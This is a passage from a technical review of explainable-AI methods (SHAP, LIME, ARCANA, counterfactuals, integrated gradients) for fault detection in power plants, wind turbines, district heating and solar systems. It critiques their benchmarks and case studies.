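Test rigs have the same problem. A ten-minute recording of one damaged gearbox would yield 1,200 half-second examples, and a network could learn to recognise that gearbox instead of the damage. Testing on a second gearbox with similar damage would reveal this. Artificially balancing the classes adds another risk. Basnet and Sen enlarged their rarer classes with synthetic cases made by blending existing ones. If they did this before dividing the data into training and test sets, some test cases were partly made from training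 cases.

A simulator also labels every fault with its exact time and cause, so a flexible model can learn fine distinctions that it could not learn from a plant's work orders. Its lead in simulation may therefore be larger than if it were trained on the plant's own data.

Simulated noise is also usually easier to handle than the errors of real instruments. Basnet and Sen first tried noise of up to 20% but capped it at 5% for "model stability", which leaves out the conditions in which their models might have differed most. Their noise varied randomly from one reading to the next, so averaging 100 readings would cut it to a tenth, but averaging would not reduce the error of a thermometer that has drifted by 5°F. Li and colleagues tested their models with missing data, which is closer to a failed instrument, though they had trained the models on similar gaps.

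A classifier can only identify the types of fault it was trained on. If the simulator data included three kinds of accident, the model will label a fourth kind as one of those three, perhaps with high confidence. Two familiar faults occurring at once can also look different from either one alone. *Approach to diagnosing multiple abnormal events with single-event training data* (Shin, Cho and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for nuclear plants.

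Henry and colleagues tested their model on unfamiliar faults by withholding each dataset from training in turn, which usually removed a whole fault type. The typical error was 10 to 13 flights for most datasets, but 19.6 for failing fans, whose condition barely shows in the averaged sensor readings. The model greatly overestimated how long engines with failing fans would last. Its damage estimate for them rose part of the way and then levelled off. The researchers regard this plateau as a visible sign of trouble, but an engineer who did not know the true answer might take it for mild damage that had stopped getting worse.

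### What newer benchmarks changed

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, found similar weaknesses in the public datasets researchers were using to compare anomaly detectors. They solved 316 of the 367 series in Yahoo's collection (86.1%) with a single line of code each. More than half needed only a rule that flags a reading if it differs from the previous one by more than a set amount. Wu and Keogh searched for suitable settings for each series separately, so they did not show that one rule with fixed settings would have found the anomalies. Still, the anomalies were easy to separate, and success on such data is poor evidence that a task needs a deep network.

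They also found that some labels were wrong, that anomalies were often far too common, and that anomalies tended to come at the end of the record, where a detector could find them by guessing. To illustrate the problem with density, they describe a pump that weakens over ten days and spoils a batch each day. A detector that flags only the first day and one that flags only the tenth each find one anomaly in ten, but the early alarm saves ten batches and the late one saves only one.

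Their replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, aims for one anomaly in each test series. A method must pick the anomaly's most likely position, and its score is the share of series in which it picks correctly. This makes results easier to compare but doesn't measure false alarms on healthy data, which need a separate test. The CARE score for wind-turbine data, published four years later, also counts false alarms.

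Simulated benchmarks have also become more realistic. The 2021 engine data that Henry and colleagues used combine simulated wear with recorded flight conditions. But every engine in the data flies until it fails, whereas airlines and power stations repair theirs. The fuzzy rules depend slightly on having data up to failure, because the researchers corrected each engine's readings with a baseline from the first fifth of its life, whose length is unknown until the engine fails. They suggest using a fixed number of early flights instead, but did not measure how this would affect accuracy.

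A model trained on a simulator will be exposed to conditions outside its training data when it is used in a plant, and its errors are likely to grow there. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) used 1,100 scenarios to test a network that imitates a slow accident simulator. The network's errors tended to be larger for scenarios further from the training data, so the researchers use that distance to decide which scenarios need the full simulator. The Idaho team's distance warning for pump diagnoses uses the same idea.

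Zhou and colleagues tested their network on field data and report that it detected typical gas-turbine faults in advance. However, none of these studies trained a readable and an opaque model on the same simulated faults and then compared the two on a working plant. Part of that comparison could be made without waiting for a fault, by counting the false alarms each model raises on the plant's records from healthy operation. A model that has learned the simulator's clean signals too closely would probably raise many.

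## Case studies of SHAP and LIME on fault classifiers

Operators who choose an opaque model for its accuracy can still use feature attributions to explain each alarm. SHAP and LIME are two common attribution methods, but they measure different things.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP takes its arithmetic from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the fault score for the present reading and a baseline score. The share of input i is

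φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f(S) is the score when the model has the observed values of only those inputs. The second bracket is therefore the change in the score from adding i to the group. The first bracket weights the groups so that the result is i's average contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added.

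Take an invented model with two inputs, the rise in cooling-water temperature and the motor current.

| Observed values supplied | Fault score |
|---|---|
| Neither (baseline) | 0.10 |
| Temperature rise only | 0.50 |
| Motor current only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.80 |

With two inputs, both weights are one half. The temperature rise adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its share is 0.50. The current adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its share is 0.20. The two shares sum to 0.70, which equals the increase from 0.10 to 0.80.

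On their own, the two readings would have raised the score by 0.40 and 0.10. Another 0.20 appears only when they occur together, and SHAP splits it equally between them. An engineer who sees only the resulting shares, 0.50 and 0.20, can't tell that the combination mattered. The 0.50 share for heat measures a change in the model's score, not the probability that heat caused the fault.

A model normally needs a number for every input, so the software must substitute a value for a missing motor current. In the usual method, which *CS-SHAP* (2025) describes, the software keeps the observed values for inputs in the group, draws the others from the data and averages the resulting scores. Another option is to use a single reference input, such as the mean flow velocity in *Data-Driven Insights into Jet Turbulence* (2025), a study of fluid flow.

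The choice of baseline can change which sensor ranks highest. If the engineer compares the same pump reading only with records from hot summer afternoons, when large temperature rises are common, the four scores might be 0.45, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80. The temperature's share then falls to 0.075 and the current's rises to 0.275, although neither the reading nor the model has changed. Both sets of shares are correct. The first explains why the score is higher than on an ordinary day, and the second explains why it is higher than on other hot afternoons, so a display that omits the baseline leaves out part of the explanation.

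Calculating exact SHAP values quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added, because M inputs form 2ᴹ groups. Salem's fouling models have seven inputs, which form 128 groups, but 29 inputs form about 537 million and 46 form about 70 trillion. The software has to average over many records for each group.

Boosted trees allow a shortcut because their scores add up, so the software can work out the shares for each tree separately and sum them. Each end point of a tree depends only on the inputs along its own path. In a tree three questions deep, that means at most three inputs, or eight groups of inputs, however many sensors the plant has. The computation therefore grows with the number, size and depth of the trees instead of doubling with every extra input. For most other opaque models, the software samples some of the groups, which takes longer and gives only estimates. Ombiro and Shibwabo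 (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems*, needed between one and a half and two hours to explain seven models. The three models without a shortcut, one of which was a small neural network, took most of that time.

### How LIME explains one reading

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complex one around a single reading. The software first makes many variations of the reading by changing its values at random. It runs the fault model on each variation and records the score. Next it weights the variations by how close they are to the original, for instance with

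w = exp(−d² / σ²)

where d is the distance from the original reading and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A variation at distance σ counts for 37% as much as the original, and one at twice that distance for about 2%. Finally, the software fits a small linear model g to the scores of the fault model f by minimising

Σ w × (f − g)²

over all the variations. The weights that g gives to the inputs are the explanation.

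Walker (2024) points out in *Improving Machine Learning Explainability with a Graphical User Interface* that LIME works with any model but is valid only locally. Suppose a model's fault score is close to zero up to a temperature difference of 13°F, climbs to 0.9 at 16°F and then stays flat. At 15°F, LIME with a narrow neighbourhood would show that each extra degree adds about 0.3. At 20°F it would show almost no effect, because the score is flat there. SHAP, with an ordinary baseline, would attribute a large share of the score to the temperature difference in both cases. At 20°F, the SHAP result would probably be more useful to a technician who wants to know why the alarm is on, while LIME's would suit someone asking whether a slightly cooler pump would clear it. Both methods also test the model on invented combinations of readings, some of which the plant could never produce if its sensors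 rise and fall together.

In the Salem interface, the user picks a random forest or a support vector machine, which separates healthy from faulty readings with a boundary, and then chooses LIME or SHAP to explain the model's diagnosis. In the example that Walker and colleagues show, the model diagnoses waterbox fouling. LIME gives the temperature difference, which is above 14.59, as the main reason. It also lists the motor current, which is between 46.52 and 258.61 amps, a range that Walker and colleagues call acceptable.

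The first reason matches engineering knowledge, since Walker and colleagues list a larger temperature difference among the main symptoms of fouling. The motor current fits less well, since it usually rises when a waterbox fouls. Another listed symptom, higher inlet pressure, could not have appeared in the explanation because the models did not use that measurement.

The cutoff of 14.59 may come from how LIME divides the data, though an engineer could mistake it for an alarm limit that the model has learned. When LIME's standard software explains tabular data, it first splits each input into ranges, normally at the quartiles of the training data, and then measures the effect of being in one range or another. If the Salem interface kept that setting, 14.59 is the value that a quarter of the training readings exceeded, and the model's diagnosis might change at a different value, such as 12 or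 17. The quartiles would also explain the strangely wide range for the motor current.

By default, the part of the interface that can show attributions compares several measurements over time, because one of the plant's diagnostics operators asked for that comparison. The user has to select an explanation to see the attributions.

### Agreement built into the data

*Abnormal Diagnosis using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Power Plants* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2020) describes a South Korean nuclear diagnostic assistant that uses SHAP as the last of six steps. The researchers built it on a simulator of a Westinghouse reactor, with 46 input variables and 20 abnormal scenarios, including failed sensors, a falling control rod and a leaking steam-generator tube.

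An autoencoder first checks whether the readings resemble anything in the training data. A second, trained only on normal operation, checks whether the plant is in an abnormal state. If it is, boosted trees classify the scenario. The system then tests that diagnosis with the autoencoder trained on that scenario alone, one of 20 such autoencoders. A large error suggests that the trees were wrong. If-then rules then check for the symptoms that operators should expect, and SHAP calculates how much each variable contributed to the diagnosis. The display lists variables that contributed at least 10% separately from those that contributed between 1% and 10%.

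Park and colleagues show the assistant correctly diagnosing an open relief valve on the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's coolant, but they don't report its overall accuracy. They chose the 46 variables by analysing the expected symptoms of each scenario, so any variable SHAP ranked first would be a recognised symptom of at least one scenario. A more informative measure would be how often the top variables were symptoms of the correct scenario, particularly when the diagnosis was wrong.

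The two steps before SHAP, the symptom rules and the extra autoencoder, could be more useful to an operator than the SHAP values. They test the diagnosis against the plant's readings without relying on the boosted trees, so they would still be useful if the SHAP values were misleading. A later version appears in *A reliable intelligent diagnostic assistant for nuclear power plants* (Park, Jo and colleagues, 2022), which mentions that operators have to distinguish more than 200 abnormal scenarios, compared with the 20 in the earlier study.

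The circularity is more obvious in a study of diesel generators that power telephone masts in Cameroon. Niyonkuru, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Performance and Fairness in Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, used 8,479 records from September 2017 to September 2018, more than 7,100 of them normal. Of the ten types of model they compared, logistic regression classified 88% of the records correctly, while two boosted-tree methods reached 99.3%.

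SHAP mostly ranked the running time per day first, with fuel consumption also near the top. Niyonkuru and colleagues regard this as useful information for operators. But nobody had inspected the generators to produce the fault labels. A short flowchart assigned them, using three conditions:

- The generator used fuel but had no running time.
- It ran for more than 24 hours a day.
- It used more fuel than its maximum.

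The models learned to reproduce this flowchart, and SHAP showed that they relied on running time and fuel. This is some evidence that SHAP works, since a method that ranked the tank's previous fuel level first would have been suspect, but it provides no new information about the generators. The 11-point gap in accuracy is not evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, because the flowchart is itself interpretable and would score 100%.

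In the paper's demonstration, a generator is recorded as running 28 hours per day. The system classes this as an anomaly, SHAP gives running time as the main reason, and the software opens a ticket for an on-site inspection. Since no generator can run for 28 hours in a day, the most likely cause is a faulty hour meter or a mistake in copying its reading. An operator could see that from the number, and a rule that displayed "impossible value, check the record" would be a better explanation than the SHAP ranking.

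The study also shows how easily people can misread the size of SHAP values. The average SHAP value for running time per day was about 0.015 in one boosted model and 12 in another, and Niyonkuru and colleagues interpret the larger value as greater sensitivity. A probability cannot change by 12, so the second model's values must be on a different scale. Ombiro and Shibwabo had the same problem with their solar data because the software explained some models in probabilities and others in log-odds (the score z that logistic regression converts to a probability). They converted each input's SHAP value to a share of its model's total before comparing models.

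### A plausible sensor with two possible meanings

The solar study had better labels, because researchers on the island of Réunion had deliberately shaded the panels of a working 4-kilowatt rooftop plant and recorded the times. Shaded cells can overheat and start a fire. Ombiro and Shibwabo kept each of the 17 shading episodes entirely in either the training or the test data. About a third of the 20,800 readings they used, each with 29 inputs, came from shaded panels.

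The table gives each model's accuracy and its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always gives the same answer. The last column gives the SHAP rank of the voltage on the panel side of the inverter.

| Model | Accuracy | Matthews coefficient | Rank of panel voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.838 | 0.526 | 1 |
| Boosted trees | 0.831 | 0.522 | 1 |
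| Decision tree | 0.820 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Logistic regression | 0.820 | 0.483 | 5 |
| Support vector machine | 0.800 | 0.435 | 1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.772 | 0.388 | 3 |
| Neural network | 0.757 | 0.387 | 4 |

A model that always predicted "no fault" would have an accuracy of 0.673. The two readable models, logistic regression and the decision tree, came within two percentage points of the best model, and statistical tests found no significant difference between them and the forest or the boosted trees. With only 17 episodes, the tests could have detected only large differences. The SHAP ranks are less certain than the scores because Ombiro and Shibwabo calculated SHAP values for versions of the models with default settings, using the same data they were trained on.

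Panel voltage received 23% of the attribution on average across the seven models, far more than any other input. This makes physical sense because when a shaded cell limits the current, a diode routes the current around part of the panel and the voltage drops. An engineer who saw voltage ranked first would probably approve the model.

But hot panels in strong sunshine also produce a lower voltage. All the shaded readings were taken between 10:00 and 17:00, while the unshaded ones ran from about 06:00 to 18:00. A model could therefore use low voltage to identify the middle of the day. To check how much the time of day mattered, Ombiro and Shibwabo trained a random forest on that input alone. It reached a Matthews coefficient of 0.44, better than the nearest-neighbour model and the neural network achieved with all 29 inputs. Voltage alone gave 0.72, better than any model in the table.

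SHAP cannot distinguish the two meanings of a low voltage, because the model's calculation is the same in both cases. The attribution may be faithful and still mislead the engineer about what the model has learned. The forest's mistakes do suggest that it relied on voltage. In three of the four episodes it missed almost completely, the voltage was between 169 and 181, closer to the typical unshaded value of 184 than to the typical shaded value of 151.

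The input with the second-largest share, at 9%, did point to the problem. It was a counter of the energy produced since the start of the day, which rises from morning to evening whether or not anything is wrong, so it partly indicates the time of day. Engineers would not list it as a symptom of shading, and Ombiro and Shibwabo call its prominence a warning sign. Operators who checked only whether the top-ranked input made sense would have missed it. Ombiro and Shibwabo recommend choosing unshaded readings from the same hours and level of sunshine as the shaded ones.

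### Turning the numbers into sentences

SHAP results normally come as coloured charts, which many plant staff have never learned to read. Amin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *A Case-study Led Investigation of Explainable AI (XAI) to Support Deployment*, wrote a program that uses fixed rules to turn the results into sentences. It labels each reading high or low by comparing it with the average in the data, and uses the sign of the SHAP value to state whether the reading pushes the prediction up or down. In a trial on public data from a gas-fired power station, the program described an air temperature of 11.37 as a low value that pushed the predicted power output higher.

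Amin and colleagues then applied the program to equipment at a British nuclear power station. One model forecast the vibration of a gearbox on a boiler feed pump from recent vibration and valve position. Another predicted thrust-bearing wear on feedwater pumps from their flow and pressure head. Neither model classifies faults, but a plant could use such predictions to spot deteriorating equipment.

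The team tried linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and an average of all three. Linear regression had the smallest error for both the gearbox and the bearing, though the margins were small. It accounted for 96% of the variation in vibration and 99.8% of the variation in wear. Amin and colleagues therefore used SHAP to explain linear models, a type that they themselves list as interpretable. In a linear model, the SHAP share of an input is just

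weight × (reading − average reading)

so an engineer could get the same information from the weights.

The sentences can also be misleading. According to the sentence for one gearbox forecast, the current vibration is low and raises the forecast. But in the paper's summary of the same model, higher vibration leads to a higher forecast. In a linear model, both statements can be true only if the sentence and the SHAP value use different averages. Someone who read only the sentence would conclude that low vibration is a bad sign.

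Even a correct sentence may be of little use. The gearbox model was meant to investigate the effect of the valve, but the most important input to its vibration forecast was the present vibration, which does not help explain why the gearbox is vibrating. For the bearing, the most important input was the flow at the time of the predicted wear, so the plant would have to know the flow in advance. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP can't connect these correlations to physical causes. They argue that staff without training in machine learning will understand text more easily than charts, but they did not test this with any staff.

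Language models can write more natural explanations than fixed rules can. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* uses a language model to turn SHAP and LIME results for an electrical fault classifier into written explanations. The classifier is a neural network with six inputs, and no single input dominates its predictions. The current in one phase can raise or lower the fault score, depending on the reading, so a sentence such as "high current in this phase indicates a fault" would be wrong for some alarms.

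The paper also describes a case in which the contributions seemed to point to a fault even though the prediction was incorrect. This can happen because SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's score and the baseline, whether or not the network has a fault. A language model given the SHAP values for a false alarm could therefore write a persuasive account of a fault that does not exist.

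The text can also go beyond the numbers. Given the shares of 0.50 for temperature and 0.20 for current from the earlier example, a language model might write:

"The cooling water is warming too much because debris has blocked the condenser tubes, which is making the motor work harder. Clean the waterbox."

The numbers show only that two readings raised a score. The language model would add the blockage, its effect on the motor and the recommended repair from its general knowledge of pumps. These additions may well be right, and a planner would find them more useful than the two numbers. But the planner would mistake them for the fault model's reasons, even though the fault model contains nothing about debris.

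Fixed rules also produce errors, as the gearbox sentence shows, but they always give the same sentence for the same input, and an engineer can trace a mistake to the rule that caused it. A language model's mistakes are harder to predict. If an explanation makes ten statements and each independently has a 98% chance of being supported by the data, all ten will be supported only about 82% of the time.

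A plant could limit this risk by printing the SHAP values next to the text. Software could also check that every sensor and number in the text appears in the SHAP output and that the text gives the correct direction for each effect. Suggested causes and repairs could go under a separate heading, with the maintenance manual or past work orders as their source. These measures would keep the text consistent with the SHAP values, but would not show whether those values match the model.

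### What agreement with engineers establishes

In most of these cases, SHAP or LIME pointed to a measurement that an engineer would expect. A much simpler program that lists the readings furthest from their usual values could often have done the same without looking at the model. At Salem it would probably have listed the temperature difference, which the interface's own chart shows to be high by historical standards. In Cameroon it would have listed the 28 hours of running time. Such a list can be useful, but it describes the equipment, not the model. If an explanation and this list would name the same sensor, an engineer's approval cannot show that the explanation is faithful to the model.

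Disagreement can be more informative. The energy counter in the solar data made no sense as a symptom of shading, and investigating it exposed a flaw in how the data had been sampled. Developers can use even roughly correct attributions to find such flaws before deploying a model, because a further test, such as training a model on the clock alone, can confirm or rule out a suspected flaw.

None of the case studies measured whether explanations helped staff make better decisions. Park and colleagues expect operators to make fewer errors and have more trust with their assistant. Niyonkuru and colleagues write that SHAP could shorten maintenance response times by 10–15% in simulated scenarios, but they don't describe any such simulation.

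The cases also give little reason to think that the plants needed opaque models. Linear regression did best on the British pumps, a flowchart would have classified every generator record correctly, and a decision tree did about as well as a random forest on the solar roof. Tuning most often selected a tree only three questions deep, which an engineer could read without SHAP or LIME. The South Korean assistant might be an exception because it must distinguish 20 scenarios using 46 variables, but Park and colleagues did not compare its boosted trees with a readable model.

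## Case studies of explaining anomaly detectors and deep networks

Anomaly detection was the most common task among the 102 papers on explainable predictive maintenance that Cummins and colleagues reviewed, perhaps partly because labelled faults are scarce. An autoencoder can detect anomalies without examples of faults, but its alarm doesn't identify the fault. On a wind turbine with some 250 measurements, staff first have to find out which measurements set off the alarm.

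### Ranking sensors by reproduction error

The simplest approach is to compare each reading with the network's reproduction of it. Because temperatures and currents have different units, the software divides each difference by the sensor's usual spread:

score of sensor i = |xᵢ − x̃ᵢ| / sᵢ

Here xᵢ is the reading, x̃ᵢ its reproduction and sᵢ the sensor's standard deviation. The sensor with the highest score goes to the top of the list. The ranking takes almost no extra computing, since the autoencoder has already calculated the reproductions to decide whether to raise an alarm.

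The ranking can mislead because an autoencoder compresses all the readings into a shorter summary and computes every output from it. An error in one input can therefore disturb all the outputs. In an invented example, three bearings on one shaft normally warm and cool together, and each reading is the number of standard deviations from that bearing's average. The autoencoder summarises the three readings as their mean and reproduces each one as that mean. The outputs match the readings until the third thermometer fails.

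| | Bearing 1 | Bearing 2 | Bearing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Reproduction | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Size of error | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Bearing 3 ranks first, but the two healthy bearings account for half of the total error. The ranking can also be wrong, because if the summary depends heavily on the faulty sensor, the network may reproduce that sensor's reading fairly well and distort the healthy ones more.

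Roelofs, Lutz and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoder-based anomaly root cause analysis for wind turbines*, trained an autoencoder on a year of 55 measurements from one of the turbines in EDP's public data, then added a steadily growing error to the following week's wind-speed readings. They used an artificial error because the farm's failure logbook did not show which sensors a correct explanation should have included. Wind speed had the highest score, but it was only slightly higher than the score for the average temperature of a generator bearing, which they had not altered.

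Dividing by the spread can also distort the scores. Roelofs and colleagues calculated the spread within the period they were examining. In a later case, several signals barely changed during the alarm, so the software divided by almost zero and gave those signals very large scores.

One remedy is a detector that tolerates bad inputs. *Sensor-error-robust normal-behavior modeling for wind turbine drive train failure prediction* (Chesterman, Nowé and Helsen, 2026) uses a masked autoencoder, which is trained to fill in hidden values. A plant could also predict each sensor with its own regression, as Voltalia does. A faulty input would still disturb the predictions that use it, but an engineer could look up which predictions those are.

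### ARCANA's sparse correction

Roelofs and colleagues kept the autoencoder and added a second calculation, ARCANA (short for anomaly root cause analysis). They assume that a fault disturbs only a few measurements, so the software looks for a small set of changes that would make the reading look normal. It minimises

(1 − α) · ½‖x_corr − AE(x_corr)‖² + α‖x_corr − x‖₁

The symbols have these meanings:

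- x is the list of actual readings at one moment.
- x_corr is the corrected list, and x_corr − x is the correction.
- AE(x_corr) is the autoencoder's reproduction of the corrected list.
- ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared differences, and ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of their absolute sizes.
- α, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily the software penalises corrections.

The first part is small when the corrected readings look normal, and the second is small when the software has changed little. Roelofs and colleagues set α at 0.8. The software starts from the reproduction errors and improves the correction step by step. For the three bearings, four possible corrections give these results:

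| Correction | Abnormality left | Penalty for changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Lower bearing 3 by 6 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Lower bearing 3 by 12 | 0 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Replace all three with their reproductions | 0 | 12.8 | 12.8 |

The second row shows the best possible correction. It changes only bearing 3, which therefore gets 100% of the blame instead of 50%. However, the correction removes only half of the deviation, and its size would be 10.5 instead of 6 if α were 0.5, so it is a poor estimate of how far off the sensor is. To rank the sensors over a whole alarm, the software averages the size of each sensor's corrections and converts the averages to percentages of their total.

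The preference for few changes can also pick out the wrong sensor. Suppose bearings 1 and 2 overheat, and the readings are 12, 12 and 0. Raising the one healthy reading requires less change than lowering the two hot ones, so ARCANA would attribute the anomaly entirely to the healthy bearing. A real autoencoder would usually have other measurements, such as load and air temperature, that indicate what the bearings should read, but the risk remains for faults that affect several closely related sensors at once.

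In the wind-speed test, ARCANA gave the altered sensor more than 80% of the total and every other measurement less than 10%. Roelofs and colleagues then tried it on two anomalies from an offshore wind farm in the North Sea. The first came from a broken wind-speed sensor, which received 45%, followed by relative wind direction with 15%. The second began after a crew refitted part of a power converter, changing the conductivity of its cooling water. ARCANA ranked conductivity first with about 12%, whereas the reproduction errors pointed to the voltage of a power pack.

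ARCANA ranked the right measurement first in all three cases, but the plain reproduction errors had also put wind speed first in the two wind-speed cases. ARCANA made wind speed's lead much clearer in those two and changed the top sensor only in the third. Two of the cases were faulty sensors, which suit a method that assumes a few isolated deviations. The third was not a fault, and the right response was to retrain the autoencoder on data from the refitted converter. Roelofs and colleagues chose the offshore cases from anomalies they had discussed with the operator, and did not compare ARCANA with SHAP or any other established method.

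### Three faults in district heating

*Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues, 2025) covers far more faults. Its data come from 93 substations, which transfer heat from a city's hot-water network to buildings, and include 73 faults that customers reported and technicians confirmed. The team tested its detector on 55 of these faults, excluding repeat reports and faults that the available data could not have revealed.

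The version the researchers judged best overall detected 60% of the 55 faults before the customer complained, on average 3.9 days ahead. Its precision was 92%, but the test included almost as many faults as normal periods, so precision in real use would probably be lower.

The published examples of ARCANA cover only three of the faults:

| Fault | Warning before the complaint | Measurement ranked first |
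|---|---|---|
| Hot-water controller left in night mode | About 24 hours | Temperature setting of the hot-water circuit |
| Defective pressure regulator | 3–4 days | Flow from the heating network |
| Failing pump that fills the storage tank | About 10 hours | Temperature at the top of the tank |

In the first case, the top-ranked measurement was the mistaken setting, which had dropped to 10°C. In the second, the flow kept falling to nearly zero, which is typical of a failing regulator. For the pump, the tank temperature received 55%, a control-valve setting 15% and the network flow 12%. The controller had probably opened the valve to compensate for the weak pump. A technician who knows the system could work back from these three signals to the pump, but one who followed only the top-ranked signal would start at the tank.

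The researchers say all three results are consistent with what the operator found. They give no figure for how often ARCANA ranked a useful measurement near the top across the other faults. Even if they had picked the three at random, three successes out of three would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05.

Anyone could now measure that rate, because the fault descriptions are public and ARCANA is part of an open-source package. The package's documentation, Energy Fault Detector's *ARCANA*, calls the method "root cause analysis", but a ranking of measurements cannot establish a root cause. According to the package's download page, PyPI's *energy fault detector*, the developers also plan to add SHAP, which would make it easier to compare the two methods on the same alarms.

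A ranking can also help staff recognise a false alarm. One version of the district-heating detector took the day of the year into account, but had often been trained on less than a full year of data. It frequently failed to reproduce the outdoor temperature. If that measurement topped the ranking, an operator could suspect that the training data had not covered the current season.

### The smallest change that would clear the alarm

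A ranking shows which readings are abnormal but not what they should have been. A counterfactual explanation gives an altered version of the reading that would not have triggered the alarm, usually with as little change as possible. The standard method minimises

cost(x′) + λ · d(x, x′)

where x′ is the altered reading, cost(x′) measures how abnormal it looks to the model, d is its distance from the real reading x, and λ sets how much that distance matters. This resembles ARCANA's formula, but a counterfactual has to clear the alarm. If the bearing detector raises an alarm when its squared errors add up to more than 6, bearing 3 would have to drop from 12 to 3. ARCANA's correction stops at 6, where the squared errors still add up to 24.

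If the software can change every signal, it tends to alter all of them slightly, which doesn't help a technician much. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Srinivasan, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) therefore restricts the changes to signals whose reproduction error stays high for more than 90% of the time window. The software adjusts these signals in 75,000 small steps to make the window look normal. The team set λ to zero because so few signals could change, so the result isn't strictly the smallest change.

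The case studies used data from a laboratory rig that pumps water in a circuit and from a truck with 11 sensor signals. They had no data from an energy plant.

| Data | Method | Alarms cleared | Signals changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump rig | All signals free to change | 72% | 100% |
| Pump rig | Selected signals only | 67% | 16% |
| Truck | All signals free to change | 93% | 99% |
| Truck | Selected signals only | 99% | 17% |

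On the rig, changing about one-sixth of the signals cleared nearly as many alarms as changing all eight. For an unbalanced pump rotor, the software lowered only the two vibration signals. On the truck, one signal had gone flat while another, which normally moves with it, kept varying. A ranking of the signals would have identified only which sensor was involved, whereas the counterfactual restored the missing movement, from which an engineer could conclude that the sensor was broken.

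Of the 4,361 windows that the rig's detector flagged, 1,573 were healthy. The software's counterfactuals cleared 68% of these false alarms and 68% of the true alarms, so finding a counterfactual that clears an alarm is not evidence of a fault. Another limitation is that the selection step relies on reconstruction errors, which can spread from a faulty sensor to healthy ones.

A technician could also mistake a counterfactual for advice. "No alarm if the stator were at 170°F" describes a healthier motor, but cooling the stator with a fan would not unclog the air intake. The altered readings may also be physically impossible. *GenFacts-Generative Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Variate Time Series* (Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods often produce implausible results. Its method, which learns what realistic signals look like, was 18.7% better on plausibility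 and did best in a study with human raters. The data were hand gestures and handwritten letters, which people can judge far more easily than the signals of a feedwater pump.

Computing time may be less of an obstacle than it was. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) trains a second network to produce counterfactuals, so each new one takes a single pass instead of thousands of steps. The tests covered 13 benchmark datasets but no energy equipment.

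### Tracing an output back through the network

SHAP and LIME can work without access to a model's internal calculations. Other methods use a network's internal calculations to find which parts of a signal influenced its output, which is especially useful for vibration recordings with thousands of values.

The most direct of these calculates the gradient, which is how much the output would change if one input changed slightly. A gradient can miss an important input. In the earlier LIME example, the fault score climbed to 0.9 at a temperature difference of 16°F and then stayed flat, so the gradient at 20°F is zero. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline, such as a normal reading of 10°F, and adding up the effect of each small step to the actual reading. It would attribute the whole rise of 0.9 to the temperature difference. As with SHAP, the result depends on the baseline.

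Hsu, Frusque and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Guided Unsupervised Fault Diagnostics for High-Voltage Circuit Breakers*, applied integrated gradients to vibration and sound recordings. A circuit breaker must cut off the current when a power line fails, and may otherwise sit still for months. The team fitted three vibration sensors to a spring-driven breaker in a laboratory and placed a microphone a metre away. They recorded 60 healthy openings and 280 with a spring that was too tight or too loose, thinned damper oil, or both a loose spring and thinned oil. Software turned half a second of each recording into a map of vibration strength by time and frequency, with 51,200 values in all.

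An autoencoder trained only on the healthy openings detected all but five of the 280 faulty ones. But all 60 healthy recordings were used for training and validation, so the study has no independent estimate of false alarms. This matters because the healthy recordings formed two groups by the day of the experiment.

To identify the types of fault, Hsu and colleagues sorted the recordings into five groups by similarity, without using the fault labels. Only 14 of the 340 recordings ended up in the wrong group. The team then trained a small classifier to reproduce the grouping and applied integrated gradients to the classifier, with the average healthy recording as the baseline. This explains why a recording belongs to one group instead of another, but not why the autoencoder raised the alarm.

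Because few people could read a map of 51,200 values, the software reduces it to a grid of five time intervals and four frequency bands. For thinned damper oil, the grid highlighted high frequencies between 100 and 300 milliseconds after the start, when the recording had an extra burst of vibration. The two groups with loose springs had similar grids, which would suggest to an expert that the faults were related. Someone who doesn't know how the breaker's parts move during those milliseconds would learn little from the grid.

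Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a network's output score among the neurons in the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 0.8, they would receive 0.6 and 0.2. Grad-CAM is designed for convolutional networks and gives coarser explanations. It takes the patterns that a late layer detected, weights them by their influence on the output, and marks their locations on a heat map.

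### Relevance on a map of the plant

Shin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI*, used relevance propagation in a South Korean diagnostic system for nuclear plants. They trained a convolutional network on simulations of normal operation and 15 abnormal events, with 391 measurements from 30 plant systems. Like Zhou and colleagues with their gas-turbine network, they arranged the inputs deliberately, giving each system its own area of an image.

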